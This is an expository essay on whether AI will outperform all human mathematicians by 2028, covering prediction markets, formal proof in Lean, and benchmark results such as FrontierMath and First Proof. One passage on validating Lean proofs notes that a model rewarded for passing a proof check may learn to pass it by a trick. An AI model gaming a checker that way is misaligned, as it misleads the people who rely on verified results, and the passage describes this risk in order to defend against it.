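# Whether AI will surpass all human mathematicians in every area of research mathematics by 2028

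## The question and the mathematics behind it

On 17 July 2025, Daniel Litt opened a prediction market on Manifold titled *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* A prediction market is a site where people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Litt asked whether, three years from that day, publicly available AI tools would have an absolute advantage over human mathematicians in all areas of mathematical research. An absolute advantage means doing the work better, regardless of what else either side could be doing.

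Litt is a professor at the University of Toronto who works mostly on algebraic geometry and number theory. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, describes him as a careful observer of AI in mathematics, sometimes sceptical and sometimes enthusiastic. His question drew much of its attention because of when he asked it. That month, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. Few mathematicians had expected this so soon, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* treats it as the tipping point for the whole subject. But olympiad problems have known answers, and nobody knew how far the same systems would get with questions that had none. In a comment that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted on 21 July, Litt pointed out that contestants spend about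 an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He also thought it was "obviously not" the case that an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with an AI model released a proof of the hypothesis.

### What research mathematicians produce

Most people think of mathematical research as proving theorems. Proofs are one product among several, and a small example shows how they hang together.

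By definition, a whole number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Adding up the odd numbers from the start gives 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, then 16, which are all square numbers. This pattern suggests the conjecture that the first n odd numbers add up to n². A conjecture is a statement that someone believes but has not proved. Adding more numbers can never show that this one holds for every n, but a proof can. Suppose the first n odd numbers do add up to n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 equals (n + 1)², so the first n + 1 odd numbers add up to (n + 1)². The claim holds for n = 1, so by this step it also holds for 2, then 3, and every whole number after that.

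Other conjectures turn out to be false, such as the conjecture that n² + n + 41 is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) for every whole number n. It holds for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and this single counterexample disproves the conjecture. Finding a counterexample can be as hard as finding a proof, and journals publish both.

A theory is larger than any of these. For example, an odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2. Replacing 2 with 3, 7 or any other number, and working out how the remainders add and multiply, gives modular arithmetic. Odd and even are its smallest case, and it lets mathematicians state questions that had no meaning before. Theory-building means creating the definitions, frameworks and programmes within which others pose and solve problems, and it takes up whole careers. Mathematicians also write surveys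 of what is known about a topic and which open problems remain, meaning precisely stated questions that the research community recognises as unanswered. They compile software, tables and databases too. Litt's question covers definitions and conjectures as well as proofs, so a system that only proved theorems, however well, would not meet its standard.

### How the subject divides into areas

Judging "all areas" requires a list of areas, and mathematicians commonly use two. The arXiv, the server where they post papers before publication, sorts mathematics into 32 categories. Two of these, information theory and mathematical physics, duplicate categories listed elsewhere on the server, and two more, "General Mathematics" and "History and Overview", are hardly branches of research. The older list is *Mathematics Subject Classification 2020 (MSC2020)*, produced by the cataloguing services Mathematical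 Reviews and zbMATH. It has 63 classes at the top level, 529 at the next and 6,022 at the finest. The 63 headings in AMS's *2020 Mathematics Subject Classification* range from combinatorics and number theory to geophysics, biography and mathematics education, so a few of these also fall outside research mathematics as most people would understand it. The editors revise the scheme every ten years. In 2020 they left the top level unchanged but retired 113 of the finest classes and added 486. On that schedule, the next revision is due around 2030, after Litt's question closes.

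Six areas give an idea of the spread:

- Combinatorics counts and arranges finite collections, such as the possible orders of a deck of cards.
- Number theory studies the whole numbers, the primes above all.
- Algebraic geometry studies the shapes that polynomial equations describe, for example x³ + 2x²y + xz = 5.
- The analysis of partial differential equations deals with equations that relate rates of change in space and time, such as those for a moving fluid.
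- Geometric topology asks which shapes one can turn into which others by bending and stretching, without cutting or gluing.
- Category theory studies patterns of relations between structures that recur from one branch of mathematics to another.

Areas of mathematics overlap, so one result may count in two of them. Quanta Magazine describes work from 2025 on the structure of card shufflings, which looks like pure combinatorics but also matters in algebraic geometry. The choice of list matters more than this overlap. A claim about 32 categories is much weaker than a claim about 6,022, since each further division adds an area where some human specialist could still be ahead. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, some fields have fewer than a dozen active researchers, and experts in one area can often barely follow the abstracts of papers in another. A comparison over all areas therefore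 sets AI against a different small group of people each time, and no one person has the expertise to judge every comparison.

### How current systems attack a problem

Developers publish little about how they train their strongest models, but the outline is well known. They start from a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. This training alone produces mathematics that sounds right but may be wrong. To make the mathematics more reliable, developers then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a number or a piece of code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the program marks each one 1 or 0, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely.

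In one common version, an attempt's score is its mark minus the average mark of its group. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts, and 8 pass with a mark of 1 while the rest get 0. The average is 0.125, so each success scores +0.875 and each failure −0.125, and the adjustment makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the eight successes. If all 64 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the method needs a reliable check and problems that the model can already solve sometimes.

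The second requirement is hard to meet for much of mathematics. A program can compare two numbers, but there is no such test for whether a new definition will prove fruitful, which mathematicians may need decades to find out. Developers can have another model do the grading, but then the model being trained also learns the grader's mistakes. In the comment that Willison reposted, Litt listed "unclear rewards" among the obstacles to autonomous research, along with long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data. Skill at proving may still carry over to other kinds of work, even though the training does not target them directly.

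When someone then gives the trained model a problem, it writes out working before answering, tries special cases, drops approaches that fail and starts again, sometimes for hours. Many systems also run several agents, which are copies of a model with different jobs. The mathematician Ernest Ryu's work with ChatGPT on an optimisation problem in October 2025, described in Quanta Magazine, illustrates why they are needed. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained correct and useful steps. Ryu checked every proof, kept the good parts and fed them back in a new prompt. A system with several agents automates this loop by having one agent propose an argument, another look for errors and a third try to fix them.

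Models also use tools. They search the literature, and by 2025 they were good at finding forgotten papers that an ordinary search would miss. They also write and run code. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write programs of up to hundreds of lines, scores their output, and creates new programs from the better ones over many generations. This works when the goal is an object a computer can score, such as an arrangement of points that avoids some pattern. It is less useful when the goal is an argument, for which the important tool is Lean.

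### Lean, Mathlib and formal proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that in practice a computer does the checking. Lean is a programming language and proof checker for this purpose. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013, and Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean, dates from 2017, according to a history by the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the language. Mathlib has over a million lines, according to the Lean website.

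The theorem about odd numbers looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ n ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The first two lines contain the statement. Lean counts from zero, so i runs from 0 to n − 1 and 2i + 1 runs through 1, 3, 5 and so on. The remaining lines give the earlier proof, with the starting case first and then the step from n to n + 1, using "ring" for the routine algebra. Lean expands these short commands into elementary logical steps and passes them to its kernel, a small piece of code that accepts or rejects each one. If we replace n ^ 2 with n ^ 3, Lean reports an error. De Moura (2025) also introduces Lean with an example about odd numbers, showing an incorrect proof beside a correct one.

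If the plus sign in 2 * i + 1 is changed to a minus, the list begins 0, 1, 3, 5, because Lean's subtraction stops at zero for these numbers and 2 × 0 − 1 comes out as 0. A theorem about the sum of that list could be proved and pass every check, but it would not be a theorem about the first n odd numbers. Agreement between the formal theorem and the problem that mathematicians meant is called statement match. The kernel cannot test it, so people have to read the statement, which they can do long before a proof exists. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib more than a year before anyone proved it.

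How much checking a proof needs depends on who wrote it. Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit the system. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second class, because a model rewarded for passing a check may well learn to pass it by a trick. For an honest author, the tick marks in Lean's editor are normally enough. A stricter check lists every axiom on which the proof rests. Three axioms are standard, and any other is a warning, because a gap filled with the placeholder "sorry" appears in the list as an extra axiom. The strictest check uses a tool called Comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate, trusted file, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, runs it through the kernel again and confirms that it proves exactly that statement.

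Even then, one has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the tool and the person who wrote the statement. The worry about the kernel is practical, since Lean has had a soundness bug, a kind of flaw that could let a false proof through, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes. The usual defence is to run the proof through several kernels written in different programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. Two newer checkers have a formal guarantee, which takes set theory for granted, that no false proof can get past them, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). With these checks, errors are much more likely to come from a wrong statement than from a wrong proof.

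A formal proof also does not show whether the theorem was worth proving. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that papers submitted to journals are judged on whether they are correct and whether they are interesting, and that Lean does not help with the second judgment, since it will certify even that 17 plus 18 equals 35. The check does not bring understanding either, as some formal proofs now run to millions of lines that nobody will read from end to end.

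For years, the labour required held back formalisation. The mathematician Floris van Doorn told Spektrum that formalising a single textbook page took days or even weeks, even with all the necessary concepts already in the library. AI has reduced this labour. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that researchers can now verify their own papers and offers instructions for anyone with a subscription to a frontier model. The libraries are growing quickly too. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that one company's agents turned 7,654 pages of reference material, much of it algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. Such coverage matters for AI's spread across areas of mathematics, because nobody can state a theorem in Lean until the library has the definitions it needs. Growing this fast is also risky, because a poor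 definition in a shared library affects everything built on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, expect that a badly run effort would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

Lean is useful for AI because it can check a whole proof automatically. Reinforcement learning no longer has to rely on problems with numerical answers, and an agent can test its own argument without a mathematician's help.

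### From contest problems to research problems

The shift from competitions to research took less than a year. After July 2025, mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began trying them on open questions. By early 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, some of the results were as good as those published in professional journals, though no single result was a great breakthrough. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?*, it became clear in mid-May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Litt's question had then been open for ten months and had twenty-six months remaining.

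## What it would mean to surpass all mathematicians

Whether AI has enough time left depends on what it has to achieve, and Litt described this in three ways on Manifold. The title of his market refers to AI outperforming "humans", and the opening question narrows this to "human mathematicians". The resolution criteria, which determine whether the market settles as yes or no, set the easiest standard of the three to meet. Litt promises to answer yes if he thinks that publicly available tools outperform "most professional mathematicians (e.g. me)" as of 17 July 2028, and no otherwise.

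The word "most" makes Litt's question weaker than the claim that AI will surpass all mathematicians. His "e.g. me" suggests a comparison with people who work in the area. If the tools outperform nine out of ten of those people, they have outperformed most of them, even if the tenth is the one who solves the hardest problems. A literal reading, which Litt can hardly have meant, could set the bar even lower. Most of the world's mathematicians cannot do research in algebraic geometry because it is not their field, so a tool could outperform most of them there and still be rather poor at it.

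In other respects his question is much stricter than asking whether AI solves open problems. The tools must produce high-quality original research in every area with very little human input, so a hundred famous solutions in combinatorics would not be enough. Definitions and conjectures count as well as proofs. The tools must also be available to the public. His question uses the plural "tools", so one system could cover topology and another number theory.

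Litt is the only judge, and he does not bet in the market. He named no panel or test, and outside his own fields he will have to rely on what other mathematicians tell him. In his interview with Epoch AI, he said that people often judge a problem's difficulty after seeing the solution. After a model finds a proof, a judge may therefore decide that the problem was not so hard and raise the standard.

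### Other bets and definitions

Litt's market links to an earlier question, which he called more precise but flawed as a proxy. It concerns a bet he made with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu in March 2025. The bet followed a social media thread against inflated predictions about AI, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) requires the best models of March 2030 to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective mathematics journals. Each paper may use up to $100,000 of computing, and nobody may give the AI detailed mathematical guidance. Litt gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

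In the comments under the bet, Litt explained that he wanted a proxy for whether the best models have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians. The $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. He understood the bet to be about a repeatable ability, but said a single feat such as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis should also count. Autonomous means the AI produces the ideas and the proof with no human mathematical guidance beyond the statement of the task.

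One commenter objected that a system might write only certain kinds of *Annals* paper, making it competitive with mathematicians but not dominant. Litt agreed that this was a subtle point. He was not sure how to settle the bet if models wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others, and said he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win. Litt has since conceded the bet, although Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes him as saying that the models did not yet seem able to do certain kinds of high-quality research.

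A PhD student in mathematics set a narrower test in Manifold's *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems*. It takes a typical open conjecture whose solution a journal would plausibly publish, and allows a year from the start of serious work. The answer is yes if a public AI system is more likely to solve the conjecture than a human mathematician. The AI may use proof checkers and run code, but people may not guide it step by step. The mathematician may work with colleagues and ordinary software, but not with AI. The test covers only solving and proving, so it leaves out creating definitions and choosing problems.

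Daniel Reeves, who writes about AI forecasts, chose stronger human opponents for his Manifold market, *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?*. The AI must solve any problem that fits on one sheet of paper and that a team of winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, could solve. The sheet may cite peer-reviewed papers as background. The AI must also beat the best humans on cost and speed, but it need not show taste in choosing questions. Reeves will cancel the market if artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes first. He takes AGI to mean AI that can do essentially all the work people can do over the internet.

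He also planned for a mixed result, in which an AI solves a famous problem but often fails on problems that mathematicians can do. He would then ask whether a human with the same abilities would be the greatest mathematician of all time. A commenter replied that an AI could write 300 *Annals* papers by finding counterexamples to conjectures and look like the greatest ever by some measures, but that answering yes would then be silly. Reeves answered that the AI does not need to make mathematicians obsolete, only to outdo them at solving problems. The imagined AI leads in number of papers because it is extremely good at one kind of task, which a single scale of greatness can hide.

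The broadest definition comes from Kyler Siegel, a mathematician at the University of Southern California who works on geometry and topology. He defines mathematical superintelligence as a machine that outdoes "any human being" at practically every part of mathematical work, research included, and does so "substantively and unambiguously" (Yang, Mulat and Chen, 2026, *Future of Math with AI, According to Mathematicians*).

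| Formulation | What AI must do | Human side | Conditions | Deadline and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litt's market on Manifold | Outperform people in all areas of research, definitions and conjectures included | "Most professional mathematicians (e.g. me)" | Publicly available tools, very little human input | 17 July 2028; Litt |
| Litt's bet with Besiroglu | Write number theory papers of 2025 *Annals* quality, repeatedly | Top mathematicians, at roughly their cost | No detailed guidance, $100,000 of computing per paper | March 2030; Litt |
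| PhD student's market on Manifold | Have the better chance of solving a typical open conjecture within a year | Professional mathematicians without AI | Publicly available system, no step-by-step guidance | End of 2030; the student, who will very likely follow expert consensus |
| Reeves's market on Manifold | Solve every problem the humans can, at lower cost and higher speed | A team of Fields medallists | Public access unnecessary, no AGI beforehand | End of 2029; Reeves |
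| Siegel's definition in Yang and colleagues | Do essentially any aspect of mathematics clearly better | Any human being | None | None |

Only Litt's market and Siegel's definition cover all of mathematical research. A yes answer to any of the others would be evidence about one part of it.

### Absolute advantage

Litt borrowed the term "absolute advantage" from economics, which distinguishes it from comparative advantage. Suppose that in one month a system could produce either 40 proofs or 8 good conjectures, and a mathematician either 2 proofs or 1 good conjecture. The system has an absolute advantage in both tasks because it can produce more of either. But the system gives up 5 proofs for each conjecture it makes, while the mathematician gives up only 2, so the mathematician has a comparative advantage in making conjectures. As long as computing is scarce, more mathematics gets done if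 people make some of the conjectures and the system concentrates on proofs.

Litt's market could therefore resolve yes while mathematicians still had useful work to do. Universities could also stop hiring mathematicians before AI surpassed them, so employment is a poor measure of whether AI is better at mathematics.

Economists say someone has an absolute advantage when they produce more from the same resources, so cost matters. Litt's bet sets a price per paper, and Reeves requires AI to be cheaper and faster, but Litt's market does not mention cost. A public system that could write the best paper of the year in every area, but for $10 million each, would fail the bet because it would exceed the budget a hundredfold. Under the market's terms, Litt would have to decide whether such a system "outperforms" a mathematician who costs only a salary.

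A similar question arises when a system succeeds only occasionally. In a comment on the bet, someone asked whether it would be enough to run thousands of copies and get a few good papers. The person who replied took the budget to mean the expected cost of a success. On that reading, if each attempt costs $50,000 and one in ten succeeds, a successful paper costs $500,000 on average, and the system fails because that exceeds the budget.

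### Which mathematicians AI has to beat

It is easy to beat some mathematician at something. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* challenges readers to find a problem that its author can solve and no frontier model can. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, uses a more demanding standard when he says that frontier models are at least as good as a solid and tireless PhD student in his area, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Both standards are well below what Litt asked for.

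AI could be compared with the typical specialist in an area, the best specialist, the whole profession together, or mathematicians who use AI. Suppose an area has 200 open problems and 50 specialists. In one year, the best specialist solves 10% of the problems, or 20, and each of the other 49 solves 1%, or 2. An AI system solves 9%, or 18. These rates are far higher than those of real specialists, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

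The system solved 18 problems, so it clearly surpasses the typical specialist, who solved 2, but not the best specialist, who solved 20. It therefore cannot have surpassed the profession as a whole, whose total includes every problem the best specialist solved.

How far the profession is ahead of its best specialist depends on how much its members' results overlap. If the other 49 solve only problems that the best specialist also solves, the total stays at 20. If they all solve different problems, it rises to 20 + 98 = 118, or 59% of the 200 problems. If each person's successes are independent of the others', the chance that nobody solves a given problem is 0.9 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 55%, so the profession solves about 45%. With only 12 specialists, the same calculation gives about 19%. A system that solved 25% of the problems in each area would then beat the whole profession in the small area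 but not in the large one.

Litt's experience suggests that the overlap is small. He told Epoch AI that some mathematicians are much better than he is overall, yet he proves theorems that they have not proved and probably could not prove in the same time. He doubted that any other mathematician could prove all of the theorems he was proving. Even within a single area, the best person for one problem may be of little use on another, so a system that outperforms the field's most admired mathematician may not outperform everyone in it.

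Mathematicians who use AI are the hardest group for the system to surpass, because they can always give it the problem and accept its answer. They should therefore solve at least the 18 problems that it solves alone. The system and the best specialist together would solve at least 20, or 38 if they solve entirely different problems, and possibly more if they help each other. The system can at most match this group unless people make its results worse.

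In solving problems, the system in the example meets Litt's standard of "most professional mathematicians" but not Siegel's of "any human being". It also fails Reeves's test if the best specialist is on the team. The PhD student's market is harder to settle. Its criteria refer to "a human mathematician", which could mean a typical one, but its title refers to "every human", and people can collaborate under its rules, so the human side could include the whole profession.

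Percentages can also mislead because a person can work seriously on only a few problems a year, whereas a company can run its system on all of them. Suppose the best specialist tries 10 problems and solves 1, while the system tries all 200 and solves 18. The specialist has the higher success rate, 10% to 9%, but the system has solved eighteen times as many problems. The PhD student's market is about who is more likely to solve a given conjecture, so the specialist would win. Litt's "outperform" could refer to either the success rate or the number of problems solved.

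Beating someone on average is also different from being able to do everything they can do. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, offers notation that helps here. For a system M, a statement T and a computing budget B, he writes

p(T | B) = the probability that M proves T within budget B.

The system's horizon is the set of statements for which this probability reaches a chosen level, such as 50%. If the system solves 30 of the 200 problems and the best specialist solves 20, the system solves more, but 5 of the specialist's 20 may lie outside its horizon. It could still pass the PhD student's test, which concerns a typical conjecture. Reeves wants the AI to solve any problem his team can, so five exceptions would matter to him unless they came from trick wording. Runge would measure the horizon with theorems that humans know but the system has never seen. This tests proving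 fairly, but it cannot show how the system compares on questions nobody has answered.

The claim that AI will surpass all human mathematicians in every area is most naturally read as comparing AI with the best specialist in each area, working without AI. Surpassing the typical specialist would not be enough, because the claim covers all mathematicians. Requiring one system to produce more than the entire profession would set a standard that no mathematician has ever met and that depends on how many people work in the field. Comparing AI with mathematicians who use AI addresses a different question, which is whether people still have anything to add.

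### What "by 2028" can mean

Strictly, "by 2028" means before 1 January 2028. Litt's market uses the phrase in its title but runs to 17 July 2028, and many people would accept any date up to 31 December 2028. These deadlines are 393, 591 and 758 days after 4 December 2026, so the most generous reading allows almost twice as much time as the strictest.

At the current pace, the difference between the start and end of 2028 is large. Litt (2026) recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* that three years earlier AI systems could not reliably add two numbers. By September 2026 they were resolving major open questions on their own. He found another year of such progress hard to imagine, but expected it. If he is right, the claim that AI surpasses all mathematicians could be false at the start of 2028 and true by the end.

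The answer may also depend on which event has to happen before the deadline. A company may have a good enough system months before releasing it, and mathematicians need more time to find out how good it is. Reeves's market counts private systems, but Litt's does not. Litt also asks what he will believe on the day of the deadline, so a good enough system released in the second week of July 2028 might come too late, because mathematicians would have had only a few days to try it in dozens of areas.

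The other deadlines all fall after the end of 2028. Reeves's market runs to the end of 2029, the bet to March 2030 and the PhD student's market to the end of 2030. If AI meets one of these early, as Litt accepts it has with the bet, that is evidence about 2028, but the claim about 2028 can still be false if AI meets one only in 2029 or 2030.

### Hard cases

A system that could prove or disprove every statement it was given, but never suggested one of its own, would easily win under Reeves's terms and the PhD student's. It would probably have won Litt's bet too, since the literature is full of conjectures and, as a commenter pointed out, disproving a well-known one can be enough for an *Annals* paper. It would fail Litt's market and Siegel's definition. Such a system is plausible. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* attributes much of the recent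 progress to training on answers that computers can check, which favours proving over posing questions.

Proving theorems and posing questions may not be entirely separate abilities. A long proof usually requires its author to state intermediate results that nobody has asked for, and sometimes to define new objects. A system that could do neither would probably fail on the hardest problems, so a system that could prove everything would already be posing questions for its own use. It might still be unable to tell which of them would interest anyone else, an ability that Litt's market requires.

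A second case is a correct proof that nobody understands. Suppose that Lean accepts a proof of a famous conjecture, the formal statement matches the conjecture, and no mathematician can explain why it is true. Measured by solved problems, the system has succeeded. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, rejects this measure because he regards human understanding as the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs as its residue. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the geometer William Thurston to similar effect. Bessis also says that the result he considers his own best theorem was only ever an informal remark at the bottom of a conference slide, so a count of published theorems would miss it.

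*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats such proofs as less of a problem, and suggests that mathematicians may come to use verified results whose full argument no individual can grasp. They have already done something similar by accepting the four colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map), whose proof relies on a computer to check more cases than a person could.

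An unexplained proof should therefore count as a solution, but explaining why the theorem is true is also research. Under Litt's terms, a system that regularly left this work to mathematicians would be hard to describe as better than them in all of research. The objection would not apply to a system that also explained its proofs better than any mathematician could.

*The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a world in which AI becomes robustly superhuman but mathematical progress stalls. Litt did not offer this as a prediction, and he later blamed the imagined failure on how academic institutions are designed. All the formulations in the table could be satisfied in that world, because they compare AI with people and do not measure how well mathematics as a whole is doing.

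The last case is a system that beats every mathematician working alone but loses to mathematicians who use it. According to Yang and colleagues, Siegel calls this type 1 superintelligence. In his type 2, adding humans to the AI makes no difference, and mathematicians are more or less obsolete. Both types satisfy his definition, but the number of people who still contribute to research would be very different.

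Type 1 would also be enough for Litt's market, provided the system could produce high-quality research in all areas with very little help, even if a mathematician could get better work out of it. The PhD student's rules lead to the same result because they forbid the human side to use AI. This comparison is clear but increasingly hypothetical, since it will be hard to find out what the best specialists could do without AI once most of them use it every day.

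In *The Dialectical Theorem*, Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) turn type 2 into an assumption they call the Solved Axiom, which states that AI can solve alone any problem that humans and AI can solve together. Kontorovich compares it to chess, where people once played in teams with computers, until the computers became so strong that a team tended to lose whenever its human overruled the computer's move. He accepts the axiom for the sake of argument, but does not believe it is true today or will be in the foreseeable future. The axiom covers only problems that someone has already posed, and Koberda proposes extending it so that AI is also better at choosing new directions and at explaining its results to people.

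In his essay, Runge writes that AI systems are already better than even the best mathematicians at proving and validating results. But he expects some human work to remain beyond AI's reach, including unexpected definitions and original research that AI would not have found on its own. If he is right on both counts, AI will fail Litt's test even though it has surpassed mathematicians at proving, because the test also covers definitions.

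## How benchmarks test research ability

Runge claims that AI already proves theorems better than the best mathematicians. One famous proof may owe a lot to luck, so the claim needs support from many problems, and benchmarks can provide that support. A benchmark is a set of tasks on which people score several AI systems under the same conditions. In research mathematics, the tasks may be problems with known answers, questions whose solutions mathematicians have not yet published, or problems nobody has solved, and a high score means something different in each case.

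### Problems with a known answer

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs, consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics typically needs several hours, and sometimes days, to solve a FrontierMath problem.

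In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the model may reason at length and run code before it submits a short Python program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. Epoch AI's software awards one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, without grading the reasoning.

When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the model then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Tier 4 now has 43 problems. Epoch AI scores models on the 41 that are not public, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the score as 98% and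 describes it as the most this test can measure.

Epoch AI changed the test between those two scores. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers. By June it had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in all. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Errors can occur in the grading software as well as in the problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a case of each from January 2026. After finding a fault in the grader, Epoch AI regraded old answers and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had answered the problem correctly. In the other case, it corrected the problem statement and reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem.

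Because 19 of the 50 problems were faulty, even a perfect mathematician might have scored only 62%. But the correction does not explain the rise. The best model of July 2025 scored about 5%, which means two or three correct answers. Even if those were all on sound problems, the model solved fewer than one in ten of the 31.

A final answer can also be right without a proof. Suppose a problem asked for the sum of the first 1,000 odd numbers. A model could add up the first few, notice that the totals are squares, and answer 1,000,000 without knowing why the pattern continues. It could also earn the point by having a program add up all thousand numbers. Guessing from early cases can fail, though. The first forty values of n² + n + 41, starting at n = 0, are all prime, but the next is 41². It takes a proof to show that the totals in the first example are always squares, and FrontierMath does not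 grade proofs.

GPT-6 Astra answered 40 of 41 questions correctly, far too many for lucky guesses, so the score is good evidence that it can find answers that take specialists hours or days. The score is weaker evidence that the model could justify those answers, and it is little evidence of how well the model would handle theorems whose content is not a number or a formula.

### Unpublished questions graded as proofs

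Eleven mathematicians set out to test proofs directly in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). On 5 February 2026, they posted ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had answered each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but had not put the answers online. Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results on the way to a larger theorem. The group kept its proofs encrypted until it released them on 13 February, so anyone who wanted to try an AI system had about a week. The group did not yet regard the ten questions as a benchmark, because there were too few of them and the paper contained no grading scheme.

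Without formal grading, people disagreed about the results. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems in the group's own tests, but only two were correct. OpenAI then entered a model it was still training. The company first thought at least five of the model's proofs were probably correct, then at least six, but mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of those. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) credits Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia with six correct results, the best performance of the round. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) also gives Aletheia six, but adds that experts disagreed about one of them. It credits OpenAI with five and all systems together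 with up to eight, though some of those may be only partly solved. In May, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether some submitted solutions were correct.

Avigad, whose institute hosted the discussion of the results, was surprised by this level of success and concluded that mathematicians have to face the fact that AI will soon prove theorems better than they can. Litt was impressed too, but he told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The garbage matters to a mathematician who wants to use a proof, because it looks as convincing as the correct proofs and somebody has to tell them apart. The conditions were also loose. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems, people had picked the best of a few attempts to present.

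The June round removed most of these doubts. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers collected new problems with proofs of at most eight pages and ran every system themselves. They first tried the candidate problems on several public models whose providers had agreed to keep no data, and discarded two because a model had found a published result that led quickly to the solution. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organisers kept.

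The organisers then tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams. A harness is software that calls a model many times, splits up the work and checks the results. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours, with no further human input.

Thirty mathematicians graded the 39 resulting solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. They knew the systems only by animal names, and at least two specialists read each solution. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. When some asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the organisers told them to consider whether they would trust a competent specialist to repair the error without anyone reviewing the repair. If so, the solution passed. Graders could not fail a correct proof for bad writing or missing citations.

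Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. The best single system was ProofCouncil, a harness from a team at ETH Zürich and Aarhus University. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports a score of six, with one problem lost to technical errors, but the organisers' later figures imply seven. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the score as "six or seven".

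Before the test, the contributors recorded how hard they had found their problems, but their estimates poorly predicted which ones the systems could solve. Larry Guth of MIT needed about two weeks, at a third of his working time, for his question in metric geometry, and no system made substantial progress on it. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti spent four to five weeks on a question about an equation with random noise, and one system solved it with a new approach that impressed the referees.

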